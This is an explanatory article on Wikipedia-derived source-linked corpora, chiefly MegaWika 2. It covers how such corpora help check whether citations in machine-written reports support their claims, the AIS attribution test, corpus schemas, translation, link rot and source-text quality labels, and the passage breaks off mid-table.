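# Source-linked corpora and the checking of citations in text written by language models

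## What does it mean for a source to support a claim?

A source-linked corpus is a collection of texts in which each citation keeps its exact place and, where possible, comes with the text of its source. Researchers build these corpora, often from Wikipedia, to train language models to write with citations and to check whether sources support the claims they are cited for. Checking matters more now that AI systems write long cited reports on request. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee et al., 2024) defines a report as a text written to meet a stated information need by finding relevant documents, expressing the information in them and citing them. Such a report can contain dozens of citations, far more than most readers will open. A person or program has to check them, and that requires a definition of a good citation.

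A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on numerical parameters that training has fitted to a very large body of text. Whatever the model can state without outside sources is stored in those parameters, generally with no record of where it came from. Researchers call this parametric memory. A model relying on it alone can still produce text that looks like references. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT commonly generated broken links and invented titles and authors.

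Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents before it answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a design in which a retriever finds documents relevant to the question and a generator, typically a language model, drafts an answer from them, often with inline citations. The documents can be private or newer than the model's training data. But the model's parametric memory still affects the answer, because the retrieved passages and the fitted parameters both shape the same next-token probabilities. Nothing in the design guarantees that a sentence is based on the document cited after it.

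A reader who opens a cited page should find grounds there for the sentence that cites it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call this property verifiability, a word they took from Wikipedia's content policy. Most readers trust citations without checking them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants put questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones from other people's questions, though random links earned less trust than relevant ones. They checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of which AI answers users prefer, irrelevant citations were associated with user preference almost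 as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively.

### Support, truth and reliance

Suppose a system writes that the library in Tarnwick, an invented town, opened in 1931, and cites a page of local history. Does the page support the sentence? That is the question of attribution. Did the library in fact open in 1931? That is factual accuracy. And did the model get the year from the page? That is citation faithfulness. The answers can come apart:

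| Text of the cited page | Real opening year | Where the model got "1931" | Does the page support the claim? | Is the claim true? | Did the model rely on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1931" | 1931 | the page | yes | yes | yes |
| "opened in 1931" (a misprint) | 1913 | the page | yes | no | yes |
| "opened in 1931" | 1931 | parametric memory | yes | yes | no |
| "opened in the early 1930s" | 1931 | the page, plus a guess | no | yes | yes |
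| a history of the town's bridges | 1931 | parametric memory | no | yes | no |

In the misprint example, the cited page supports the sentence, but the reader still gets a false date. Comparing the sentence with the page won't expose the error, so a checker needs a second source, such as a newspaper from the opening day. In the "early 1930s" example, the sentence happens to be right and the model did use the cited page, but a reader who opens that page won't find the year.

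If a model recalls the year from memory and the page it cites happens to agree, the output is identical to one based on the page. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document stating exactly that. The model may have drawn on the document, or it may have had the answer already and matched a passage to it afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, still found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Post-rationalization is harmless to someone who only needs the opening year and will open the page. Wallat and colleagues have legal and medical work in mind, where the sources are complicated and a reader may mistakenly trust a post-rationalized citation as an account of how the system reached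 its answer.

Their definition of a faithful citation also requires that the document support the statement. It seems cleaner to use "faithfulness" to mean reliance alone, since otherwise we would have no name for the "early 1930s" case. Either way, reading the output won't show whether the model relied on the document. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, point out that evidence about reliance requires an intervention, such as changing the source and seeing whether the answer changes too.

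Papers in this literature use the same terms differently, which can mislead anyone who reads the scores without the definitions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use "factuality" for truth and "attribution" for support by the cited evidence. *Nomad* (2026) defines factuality as support by the cited sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, report the "factual accuracy" of citations from 14 models, but their check fails a claim whenever the cited page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain, so a true sentence that cites an irrelevant page counts as a factual failure. Low scores on that check indicate poor citations but are only weak evidence of how many sentences are false.

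### The "according to" test

Support is the easiest of these properties to check at scale, because the checker needs only the text and the cited page. The standard definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). Earlier studies of invented content in machine-written text used their own criteria, mostly specific to one task such as summarization, and Rashkin and colleagues wanted one formal definition that applied across tasks.

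A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* that the system has supplied if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

That works for a sentence that can stand alone, and many can't. The running example in the paper is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. The system gives the title and release date, the user asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies that he was 25. No page could support "he was 25 years old" taken by itself, because the sentence leaves open who and when. AIS therefore replaces it with its *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning without needing the conversation around it: George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The full definition has four conditions:

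1. The system supplies passages *P* along with the sentence.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. The explicature is a declarative statement that stands alone once the reader knows the time of speaking. (Questions drop out here.)
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*", followed by the explicature.

The source in the Harrison case is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The hearer has to work out his age by subtraction and take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's, and AIS permits both steps. If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles", the sentence would have failed condition 2, because nothing earlier in the conversation identifies the band.

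It is unclear how much the hearer may add to what the source says. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source with the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement concerns the theatrical versions. The generic hearer is an idealization. In practice, five trained raters judged each item, and the majority decided. The raters first judged whether they could understand the output with the source hidden, because a visible source can lead people to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the output. Anything less than full support counted as a no, including a slightly altered detail or misleading wording.

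Raters agreed fairly well on the support question. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. When two of the paper's authors rated small samples from two of those datasets, the raters' agreement with them was lower, at 0.61 and 0.54. Most disagreements arose because the source or the output was vague, such as when a document gave only a surname and the answer gave a full name. The authors tended to judge such cases more strictly.

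AIS is designed not to assess whether a statement is true. It takes the source as given and leaves source quality to other measures. Mayfield and colleagues likewise assume that the documents are truthful. A statement that fails AIS may still be true. Human-written reference summaries of news articles passed only 54 percent of the time. One summary put the football club Blackpool at the bottom of its division, a detail that wasn't in the article, perhaps because the article's writer assumed that sports readers knew it.

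AIS also doesn't establish that a model relied on the source, as one of the paper's sanity checks happens to show. Rashkin and colleagues had two versions of a model answer questions without the relevant document in their input. Raters still found 22 and 25 percent of the understandable answers attributable to that document, compared with 87 and 88 percent for versions that had received it. The versions without the document can't have got their supported answers by reading it while answering.

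Later work has mostly kept the test but allowed more than a yes-or-no answer. Liu and colleagues apply AIS to a sentence and all its citations together, then grade each citation separately as giving full, partial or no support. In their example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each benefit. Each source supports only part of the sentence, but together they support all of it, and a system shouldn't lose credit for combining them. *CiteEval* (2025) has raters score citations on a scale with a maximum of 5 and attribute any fact that the available context can't account for to the model's own knowledge. *AttriSwarm* (2026), which checks answers against image crops of the cited pages, adds a label for evidence too unclear to judge. Its instructions allow ordinary arithmetic, as AIS does, but don't accept missing context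 as support. Mayfield and colleagues also require the sentence to answer something the report's requester needs to know.

Some recent work leaves out the context of a claim. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes AIS as a test of whether identified material supports a generated statement, which is accurate but omits the condition that a reader can understand the statement. The automated judge in *Nomad* receives only the claim and the source's content, and the user prompt in *SEVA* (2026), a system for checking attribution, has slots only for a claim and a source. This doesn't matter for the sentence about the Tarnwick library, but "he was 25 years old" can't be checked without context unless someone has first rewritten it to say who "he" is.

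### Subclaims and partial support

Automated checkers often treat the "according to" test as a question of entailment, which is whether one text implies another. An entailment model takes the source as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis, and returns a verdict. Many of the datasets behind such models label each pair of texts as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The neutral label then covers both a page that supports most of a sentence and a page that supports none of it.

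That works poorly for ordinary prose, where one sentence often states several facts. In an example from *SEVA*, the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source gives 500 volunteers from 8 nations. Only the headcount matches. Under AIS the sentence correctly fails, but the verdict doesn't show which fact is unsupported. A checker can find it by dividing the sentence into subclaims, each of which states a single fact and can be checked alone.

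Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, automated the splitting. They prompted the language model GPT-3.5 to break Wikipedia sentences into subclaims that each state a single fact, with an average of three per sentence. Human workers found that the subclaims covered the whole sentence in 92.3 percent of cases, and that 97.7 percent of the subclaims represented it correctly. Workers then labelled each subclaim as supported, partially supported or not supported by the web page the sentence cites. A sentence counts as supported if all its subclaims are supported, as unsupported if none is even partially supported, and as partially supported otherwise.

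By that rule, 54.7 percent of the sentences in the development set were partially supported. This figure can't be taken as an estimate for Wikipedia at large, because Kamoi and colleagues had already discarded sentences that a weaker model classified as fully supported, along with those that yielded only one fact or more than six, which left 16.3 percent of the original sentences. Still, the cited pages fully supported 55.8 percent of the subclaims but only 33.0 percent of the sentences, which shows how a sentence can lack full support even when most of its subclaims have it.

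Splitting a claim into separate facts can lose the relation between them, which is part of the claim. If "the mayor resigned after the audit" is split into a resignation and an audit, a page that puts the resignation first will support both pieces while contradicting the original claim. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries for this reason. The pieces can also still be too large. In *WiCE*, 18.2 percent of the subclaims had only partial support.

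Testing any of these definitions requires examples, and invented ones are poorly suited to it. Kamoi and colleagues note that when people write contradictory claims for an entailment dataset, they leave patterns, sometimes single words, that a model can exploit without properly comparing the two texts. A source-linked corpus instead pairs sentences that people wrote for publication with the pages they cited. MegaWika 2 contains many such pairs, linking Wikipedia articles in 50 languages to the scraped text of their web sources. The pairs aren't labeled for whether the page supports the sentence. The editor who cited the page presumably thought it did, but the page may support all of the sentence, half of it or, if the site has changed since, none of it.

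## What does a corpus of articles linked to their sources contain?

To test whether a cited page supports the text, a checker has to know which sentence, and preferably which words, an editor cited the page for. Wikipedia's markup records this, because editors insert each citation at a particular point in the text. The early corpora built from Wikipedia discarded this information, and later ones have kept more and more of it.

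### From whole articles to positions in a sentence

In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) built the WikiSum corpus to train models that write Wikipedia articles. They treated each article as a summary of its sources. They collected the text of the web pages cited by each of about 2.3 million English articles. Half of the articles had two citations or fewer, so they also searched Google for each section title and added ten pages, excluding Wikipedia itself and near-copies of the article. They combined all of this text into one pool per article.

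The cited pages were much more useful than the search results, though far shorter. The median article had about 2,300 words of cited text and about 49,000 words of search results. A model given only the cited pages wrote introductions that scored 22.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the real introduction. A model given only the search results scored 2.8, and one given both scored 34.2. These results are a good reason to collect citations, but WikiSum doesn't help with checking them because it records only which pages belong to an article, not which page belongs to which sentence.

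Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *WebBrain*, collected 14.86 million English Wikipedia pages and 259.5 million references. Their training examples pair an article's introduction with passages from up to five references. Many sentences in the introductions had no reference mark, so Qian and colleagues assigned marks to them by counting shared words. Their score for a sentence and a reference is

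P = |((Q ∪ T) ∩ V) − S| / |T − S|

where T is the set of words in the sentence, V the words in the reference, Q the words in the article's title, and S a list of "stop words" such as "the" and "in". Apart from the small bonus for title words, this is the share of the sentence's meaningful words that also occur in the reference.

The sentence "The library opened in 1931" has a P of 1 against a page that reads "The library, opened in 1913, gained a new wing in 1931", because its meaningful words, "library", "opened" and "1931", all occur on the page. Yet the page contradicts the sentence. Qian and colleagues also used P to discard references that scored below a threshold, since some Wikipedia citations are wrong. This filter is sensible for training a model to write, but it's a problem for studying support, because it tends to remove the mismatches that such a study needs to count, and some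 of the remaining links are guesses that no editor made.

*MegaWika* (Barham, Weller and colleagues, 2023) returns to the citations as editors placed them. It pairs passages of one to three sentences, each ending in a web citation, with the text of the cited pages. The first version has 71 million pairs from 13 million articles in 50 languages, mostly from Wikipedia as it stood in April 2022. Each pair also includes an English translation of the passage where needed, questions and answers that a model generated from the passage, and an automatic analysis of the events it describes.

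Each pair holds only one source, however, so the format can't represent a passage that draws on two. Each record also includes the full article but doesn't mark where the passage appears in it. Some passages aren't prose. When the authors rated 150 entries, passage extraction averaged 4.47 out of 5, but the poorly rated passages included a list of entertainment awards run together and a table of planned shopping malls flattened into one line.

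MegaWika 2 (Barham, May and Van Durme, August 2025) stores the whole article as a structure and no longer uses the pair as its basic unit. It records where in a sentence each citation appears. A sentence can have any number of citations, to books and other offline sources as well as web pages.

| Corpus | What a source is linked to | Languages | Pages | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSum (2018) | a whole article | English | 2.3 million | 87 million, including search results |
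| WebBrain (2023) | an introduction, with some sentence links added by word overlap | English | 14.9 million | 260 million |
| MegaWika (2023) | a passage of one to three sentences | 50 | 13 million | 71 million |
| MegaWika 2 (2025) | a position in a sentence | 50 | 77 million | 172 million web citations |

### How an article becomes a record

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes a full copy, or dump, of each language's Wikipedia about twice a month and removes old ones from its server within months. MegaWika 2 starts from the dumps of 1 May 2024. Each article in a dump is a block of wikitext, the markup that editors type, which mixes prose with links, citations and formatting commands.

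The extraction software splits each dump into files of up to 1,000 pages, drops certain kinds of page, and parses the rest. Wikitext is hard to parse because much of an article's content sits in templates, reusable blocks of markup that other pages include and fill in with their own values. An infobox, the panel of facts beside an article, is a template, and so are most citations. Each language's Wikipedia names its templates in its own way, with many exceptions, and an article can borrow templates from another language's site. For infoboxes and image links, Barham, May and Van Durme compiled lists of the names used on each Wikipedia, partly by hand, and gave those lists to the parser.

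An existing open-source parser reads the wikitext. Custom code then cleans up the text, removes links to images, finds the paragraph boundaries and splits each paragraph into sentences. It also resolves repeated citations. A Wikipedia editor can define a source once, give it a name, and then cite it by name alone. Unless the code connects these short citations to the full one, they aren't linked to a source.

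The result is a list of *elements* in the order in which they appear: headings, paragraphs, tables, infoboxes, and blocks of mathematics, code or preformatted text. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* notes that most builders of training corpora instead parse a dump with their own script and flatten it into plain text, which loses the structure. Keeping tables separate from paragraphs should prevent many of the problems with flattened tables in the first MegaWika.

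A paragraph contains sentences, and each sentence has its own list of citations. Headings also have a list of citations, but each table or infobox has only a single field of raw wikitext. If an editor cites a census for the population figure in a town's infobox, the citation is kept in that wikitext, and anyone who wants to check the figure has to parse the infobox first.

The software then tries to download each cited web page and extract its text, which worked for 63 million of the 172 million web citations.

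### A worked example

Suppose that French Wikipedia has an article on Tarnwick, and that an editor has typed this sentence:

```
La bibliothèque a ouvert en 1931<ref name="Hale">{{cite web
|url=... |title=Tarnwick |quote=The library opened in 1931}}</ref>
et a brûlé en 1968<ref>{{cite book |last=Moss |title=Tarnwick
|year=2001}}</ref>.
```

The library opened in 1931, according to a web page, and burned down in 1968, according to a book. With the main field names from the MegaWika 2 schema, the sentence would look like this:

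```
{
  "text": "La bibliothèque a ouvert en 1931 et a brûlé en 1968.",
  "translated_text": "The library opened in 1931 and burned down in 1968.",
  "trailing_whitespace": " ",
  "citations": [
    {
      "content": "<ref name=\"Hale\">{{cite web ...",
      "char_index": 32,
      "name": "Hale",
      "url": "(address of the web page)",
      "source_text": "... The library opened in 1931 with 4,000 books ...",
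      "source_snippet": "The library opened in 1931",
      "source_quality_label": 5
    },
    {
      "content": "<ref>{{cite book ...",
      "char_index": 51,
      "name": null,
      "url": null,
      "source_text": null,
      "source_snippet": null,
      "source_quality_label": null
    }
  ],
  "citations_needed": []
}
```

`char_index` is the character offset, the number of characters before the citation in the sentence once all citations are removed. The first citation is at 32 because "La bibliothèque a ouvert en 1931" has 32 characters, including spaces. The next words, " et a brûlé en 1968", add 19, so the second citation, to the book, is at 51, just before the full stop.

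Two details can throw the count off. The schema doesn't specify whether counting starts at 0 or 1. The example assumes 0, as most programming languages do, and a user should test this on a few real records. The offset also counts characters, not bytes. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, each accented letter here takes up two bytes, so a program that counts bytes would place the citations at 33 and 54. (The sample values in the paper's appendix don't help, since they don't come from one record. The sample offset is 39, which in the sample sentence about *Wuthering Heights* would put the citation in the middle of the word "roman".)

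With these offsets, a checker can tell that the web page is cited after the claim about the opening and the book after the claim about the fire. Without them, it would have to test the web page against the whole sentence. Because the page doesn't mention the fire, the checker would mark the sentence as partly supported, even though the editor had cited everything correctly.

An offset shows where a citation stands, but not how much of the preceding text it covers. The book cited at position 51 might cover only the fire, or the opening too. A citation at the end of a paragraph might cover the last sentence or the whole paragraph. Editors follow conventions loosely, and a program that uses the offsets has to guess which convention applies.

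The `content` field keeps the citation as the editor typed it. `trailing_whitespace` records whether a space followed the sentence, so that a program can reassemble the paragraph exactly. `source_quality_label` is a model's estimate of how usable the scraped text is. `citations_needed` lists the offsets of "citation needed" tags, which editors add to claims they think lack a source.

`source_snippet` may be the most useful field for checking whether a source supports a claim. Some citation templates let editors quote the part of the source that backs the claim, and when they do, a checker can start with one sentence instead of a whole page. But the software looks for the quotation only in a template parameter called `quote`, so it misses quotations stored under a French or Japanese parameter name.

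### Translation and added data

A second set of programs translates every sentence and heading into English with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, an open translation model. Translating about a billion sentences and headings took just over two weeks on a shared pool of 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Translating 180 million sentences for the first MegaWika had taken months.

English is a useful common language here because Wikipedia's editors often cite across languages. In the first MegaWika, Barham, Weller and colleagues found that only 33 percent of the web citations in the 49 non-English Wikipedias led to pages in the Wikipedia's own language, while 48 percent led to English pages and 19 percent to pages in a third language. On Arabic Wikipedia, 9 percent of the cited pages were in Arabic, and Xhosa Wikipedia cited no Xhosa pages. The French sentence about Tarnwick, with its English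 source, is therefore fairly typical, and a checker that handles only English could compare the translated sentence with the page directly.

It would have to trust the translation, however, and there is little evidence that the translation is accurate. Barham, May and Van Durme had no correct translations to compare with, so they measured fluency. They sampled 500 translated passages per language from each translation system and computed their perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. The new translations had lower perplexity than the old ones in most languages, but Arabic and Persian were clear exceptions and Thai was a milder one. The samples weren't drawn in quite the same way for the two corpora. Both NLLB-200 and one of the two older systems also had lower perplexity on small languages than on large ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

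Even if a translation were fluent, it could still be too inaccurate for checking citations. "The library opened in 1913" is as fluent as "The library opened in 1931", but a citation check has to distinguish them. Translating one sentence at a time can also introduce errors. If the French article continues with "Elle a rouvert en 1972", "elle" refers to the library, but a system that sees only this sentence may well produce "She reopened in 1972".

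The offsets don't apply to the translations either, because they count characters in the original `text`, and the schema has no corresponding positions for `translated_text`. Position 32 in the English version of the Tarnwick sentence, for example, falls within the word "burned". Someone who works only with the translations can tell which sources a sentence cites, but must align it with the original to find which part of the sentence each citation follows.

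A final set of programs adds information about the article as a whole. `cross_lingual_links` lists the titles of articles on the same topic in other languages, so researchers can compare how, for example, the French and Spanish articles cite their sources. `first_revision` and `last_revision` give the dates of the article's creation and latest edit. When editors turn a page into a redirect, which forwards readers to another page, or turn a redirect back into an article, the recorded creation date seems to change to the date of that conversion.

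### Excerpts with citations

Each article also has a second, simpler list called `excerpts_with_citations`. Each excerpt is a sentence with at least one citation, preceded by the two sentences before it in the same paragraph, or by fewer if the paragraph starts later. The software pairs the excerpt only with the citations of its last sentence. Barham, May and Van Durme provide the list mainly to make comparison with the passages of the first MegaWika easier.

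The rule looks harmless, but it loses quite a lot. Take a paragraph of five sentences:

1. The library opened in 1931. *(cites source A)*
2. Its architect was Edith Moss.
3. It burned down in 1968. *(cites source B)*
4. A new building opened in 1972. *(cites source C)*
5. It has two floors.

The paragraph yields three excerpts:

| Sentences in the excerpt | Sources paired with it | What goes missing |
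|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 1, 2, 3 | B | source A, which sentence 1 cites |
| 2, 3, 4 | C | source B, which sentence 3 cites |

The second excerpt includes the claim that the library opened in 1931 but not the source for it. A checker that compares the whole excerpt with source B will probably find the opening date unsupported, although source A is one line away in the article. A model trained to write the excerpt from source B also learns to state an opening date that source B may not contain, which is close to what citations are supposed to prevent.

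No excerpt includes sentence 5, because no citation follows it. Excerpts also leave out any sentence more than two sentences before the next citation. Because they omit many uncited sentences, excerpts are a poor basis for estimating how much of Wikipedia lacks sources.

The excerpts also overlap. Sentence 3 is in two of the three, whereas the passages of the first MegaWika never shared text. Splitting the excerpts at random into training and test sets will put some sentences in both and inflate the test scores. Splitting by article avoids this.

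The list of elements still contains all of the links missing from the ready-made excerpts. A user who needs them can build new excerpts that keep every sentence's citations, though this takes some extra programming.

### What the counts include

Barham, May and Van Durme report these totals:

| | All 50 languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 77 million | 10 million |
| Headings | 183 million | 33 million |
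| Paragraphs | 336 million | 68 million |
| Sentences | 1 billion | 228 million |
| Citations | 237 million | 74 million |
| Citations to web pages | 172 million | 57 million |
| Web citations with extracted text | 63 million | 22 million |

That is about one citation for every four sentences overall and one for every three in English. More than a quarter of the citations, 65 million, are to sources other than web pages, and these usually have no text to check against.

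Many of the 77 million "articles" in the first row aren't encyclopedia articles. A dump also contains other pages, such as templates, descriptions of image files, and category pages, which list articles on a theme. The software removes a page only if its wikitext contains `#redirect` or `{{website-stub}}`, or if its title contains `Category:`. This rule doesn't exclude templates or file descriptions. It also leaves in most stubs, which are very short articles awaiting expansion, because `{{website-stub}}` marks only stubs about websites. The rule works best in English. It misses French category pages, for example, because their titles begin with `Catégorie:`. The English dump of May 2024 had 24 million pages, of which about 10 million are in the corpus.

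MegaWika 2 has fewer usable sources per article than the original MegaWika in 48 of 50 languages, because it adds many pages with very few citations. In all 50 languages, most of the titles that occur in either corpus occur only in MegaWika 2. For titles that occur in both, the newer software found more web citations per article in all but four languages (Marathi, Mongolian, Polish and Swedish).

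The average of about three citations per article, from 237 million citations and 77 million articles, therefore doesn't describe a typical Wikipedia article. For their own analyses, Barham, May and Van Durme leave out pages with a colon or a slash in the title, as in `Template:` or `Talk:`. This filter is rough, since it would also remove the articles on *Mission: Impossible* and AC/DC, and it leaves the stubs in.

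The citation count, by contrast, is too low, because the parser misses some citations. It recognises the standard `<ref>` tags and several template families, including `cite`, `citation` and `rp`. It doesn't yet recognise others that the paper calls "high-impact", among them `harv`, `sfn`, `webbref` and `bookref`. The `sfn` template produces a short footnote such as "Moss 2001, p. 12", with the book's full details in a list at the end of the article. Editors tend to use it when they repeatedly cite different pages of the same few books. The corpus may record very few citations for an article written that way, even if it is among the best sourced on Wikipedia.

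Coverage also varies by language. *A Comprehensive Dataset of Classified Citations with Identifiers from Multilingual Wikipedia* (2024) explains that editors can use either English citation templates or those of their own language, and that the main effort was listing the templates for each language. Barham, May and Van Durme plan to extend their own list and to measure how many citations they miss in each language. Until they do, an empty `citations` list is weak evidence that an editor left a sentence unsourced, and a difference in citation rates between two languages may come from the parser.

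WebBrain has 260 million references for English Wikipedia, while MegaWika 2 has 57 million English web citations, and the gap is unexplained. Barham, May and Van Durme tried to find the reason. They asked for the full WebBrain dataset but received no reply, so they used the 500 articles that Qian and colleagues had published as a sample. They found 494 of these articles in MegaWika 2, with an average of 22 web citations each, slightly more than the average of 19 references in WebBrain.

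They call the discrepancy concerning and leave it unresolved. Their figures also look inconsistent. Of the 500 sample titles, 447 (89 percent) occur unchanged in MegaWika 2, but MegaWika 2 has only 9.8 million English pages, so it could contain at most two-thirds of WebBrain's 14.86 million pages if those were all different. Either the sample over-represents well-established articles or WebBrain counts some pages more than once. In both cases, WebBrain's larger total does not prove that MegaWika 2 is missing 200 million citations.

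### The public release

According to its dataset page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the downloadable version of *MegaWika 2* leaves out the scraped text of the sources, which the version in the paper includes. The page also lists 71 million successfully scraped web citations, compared with 63 million in the paper, and gives no reason for the difference.

In late May 2026 the page still listed only version 2.0, which was built from the dumps of May 2024 and so lacks anything editors have added, corrected or re-sourced since. Smaller updates with new and changed articles may follow, according to the page. Barham, May and Van Durme designed their software for monthly updates and have saved many of the later dumps, but they had processed only the first set at the time of their paper.

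To fill in `source_text`, a user runs the dataset's script, which downloads the cited pages again. The script fetches whatever each address returns that day, so two groups that rebuild the corpus a year apart will have the same sentences and offsets, but their source texts will not be identical.

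## How much of the cited source text is usable, and what do the quality labels measure?

Barham and colleagues extracted text for only 37 percent of the web citations in MegaWika 2, which is about a quarter of all its citations. The usable share is smaller, because some of the extracted texts are error messages, advertisements or lists of unrelated headlines.

### Where the text goes missing

The scraper requests each cited address, times out after ten seconds, and skips any page longer than a million characters. It then extracts the readable text, including tables and links. It doesn't handle PDF files, a common format for court rulings, government reports and journal articles. Barham and colleagues estimate that ordinary web pages make up about 95 percent of the sources by size, so PDFs are probably a small part of the overall loss. Articles on law or medicine may well lose more. Pages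 that load their content with JavaScript tend to yield almost no text.

Finally, the software discards any text of fewer than 100 words, which it counts by splitting the text at spaces. In English this mostly removes error messages and paywall notices. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a full-length Chinese news report may count as only a few dozen words and be discarded. Japanese and Thai pages are at risk for the same reason. The problem depends on the language of the source, not the article that cites it, so Chinese Wikipedia keeps its English sources, while an English article may lose the text of a Chinese newspaper it cites. The first MegaWika used a minimum of 500 characters, which mostly avoids the problem, and Barham and colleagues plan to revise the new rule. Until then, users can find the affected citations through the `source_extract_error` field, which holds messages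 such as "Text is too short (50 words)".

The scraper also failed to download many pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, which limits how quickly a program can download from it. Wikipedia encourages editors to archive their sources in case the originals disappear, so the corpus is missing many of these archived sources.

In most languages, the share of web citations with extracted text is lower than in the first MegaWika, even without the Wayback Machine links. (English seems to be an exception. On the dataset's page, Barham and colleagues report a rise from 32 to 41 percent.) To find out why, they drew 30 citations at random from those whose text the first MegaWika had captured and MegaWika 2 had not, again leaving out the Wayback Machine. They ran the new scraper on these pages a second time, some weeks after the main run:

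| Result of the second attempt | Pages |
|---|---|
| Text extracted | 2 |
| Server answered "not found" | 9 |
| Server answered "forbidden" | 7 |
| Connection failed after repeated attempts | 6 |
| Server took too long to respond | 1 |
| Page had a skeleton but no content | 3 |
| Page had too few words | 2 |

The two pages with too few words were a product listing and a set of images promoting a mobile app, so neither was much of a loss.

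Barham and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia's sources are gradually becoming inaccessible. The nine "not found" responses fit that conclusion, and some of the six failed connections may be sites that have closed. But "forbidden" often means only that a site blocks automated visitors, and a reader with a browser may be able to open the page. With only 30 pages in the sample, nine "not found" responses are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. The first MegaWika also had text for every page in the sample, so the results are little help in judging sources whose text is missing from both versions.

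### Link rot and replication

Link rot is the gradual loss of web pages that citations point to. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) measured it for the Pew Research Center on 50,000 English Wikipedia pages from spring 2023, with just over a million reference links. They found that 11 percent of the links were dead and 54 percent of the pages had at least one dead link. They used a conservative definition, counting a linked page as dead only if its server had disappeared or returned one of nine error codes, which don't include "forbidden". A linked page whose content had changed counted as alive.

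About 60 percent of the English web citations in MegaWika 2 have no text, which is far more than 11 percent. The two samples differ, but link rot probably explains only a minority of the missing English text. The rest is probably on pages that still exist but that the scraper couldn't read. Barham and colleagues are more pessimistic and put the possible gain from a sturdier scraper at about 15 percent at most. But they base that estimate on the same 30 pages and treat every "forbidden" response as largely beyond their control, although they also suggest that sending requests through a pool of proxy servers might help.

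Archives can replace many dead pages. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam looked up the 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study, which also covered news sites, government sites and the general web. Of the 5.4 million addresses, 26 percent were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of most of the dead pages, so about 10 percent of all the addresses had neither a live page nor a saved copy. Another 18 percent were online but had no saved copy. The Internet Archive counted a page as alive if the server returned a success code, even if the page displayed an error.

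The lack of a saved copy is fairly weak evidence that a model made up a dead link's address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) classifies a dead link as "stale" if the Wayback Machine has ever saved the page and as "hallucinated" if it hasn't. But in the Pew sample, where every address came from a real web page or a crawl of the web, more than a third of the dead addresses had no saved copy. Under that definition, those addresses would count as hallucinated.

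Link rot is a particular problem for users of the public release of MegaWika 2, who have to download the sources again. Suppose a research group downloads the sources for 10,000 citations and finds that 70 percent of them support the sentences that cite them. When a second group repeats the study three years later, some of the pages are gone. If the second group drops those citations, its sample will lean toward newer sources, because old pages are more likely to have disappeared. Chapekis and colleagues found that 38 percent of general web pages from 2013 were gone by October 2023, compared with 8 percent of those from 2023. If the second group counts the missing pages as failures, the support rate falls even though nobody has edited the articles. Other addresses now lead to different text, which the second group may not notice. Unless the first group kept its copies, neither group can tell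 how much of the difference comes from the checker and how much from changes to the pages.

The quality labels can go out of date in the same way. A label in the public release rates the text that Barham and colleagues scraped, so a page that has since turned into an error message may still be labeled 5.

### The text quality labels

Servers often send an error page with a status code that means success, so the scraper saves the page as if it were the source. Barham and colleagues didn't want to choose one cut-off for every user, so they kept these texts and gave each a text quality label from 1 to 5.

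Two of the authors first rated 100 texts on a 100-point slider, without written criteria, and discussed the 25 they disagreed on most. They then wrote descriptions of five classes, relabelled the 100 texts and labelled 100 more. They don't report how well their own labels agreed.

Two hundred texts in 50 languages is only four per language, too few to train a model on. Barham and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label another 50,000, with 1,000 from each language. The prompt contained the first 2,000 characters of the text, its web address and the descriptions of the classes. They compared GPT-4o's labels with the human ones using three measures of correlation, each of which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship:

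| Measure | Five classes | Three classes |
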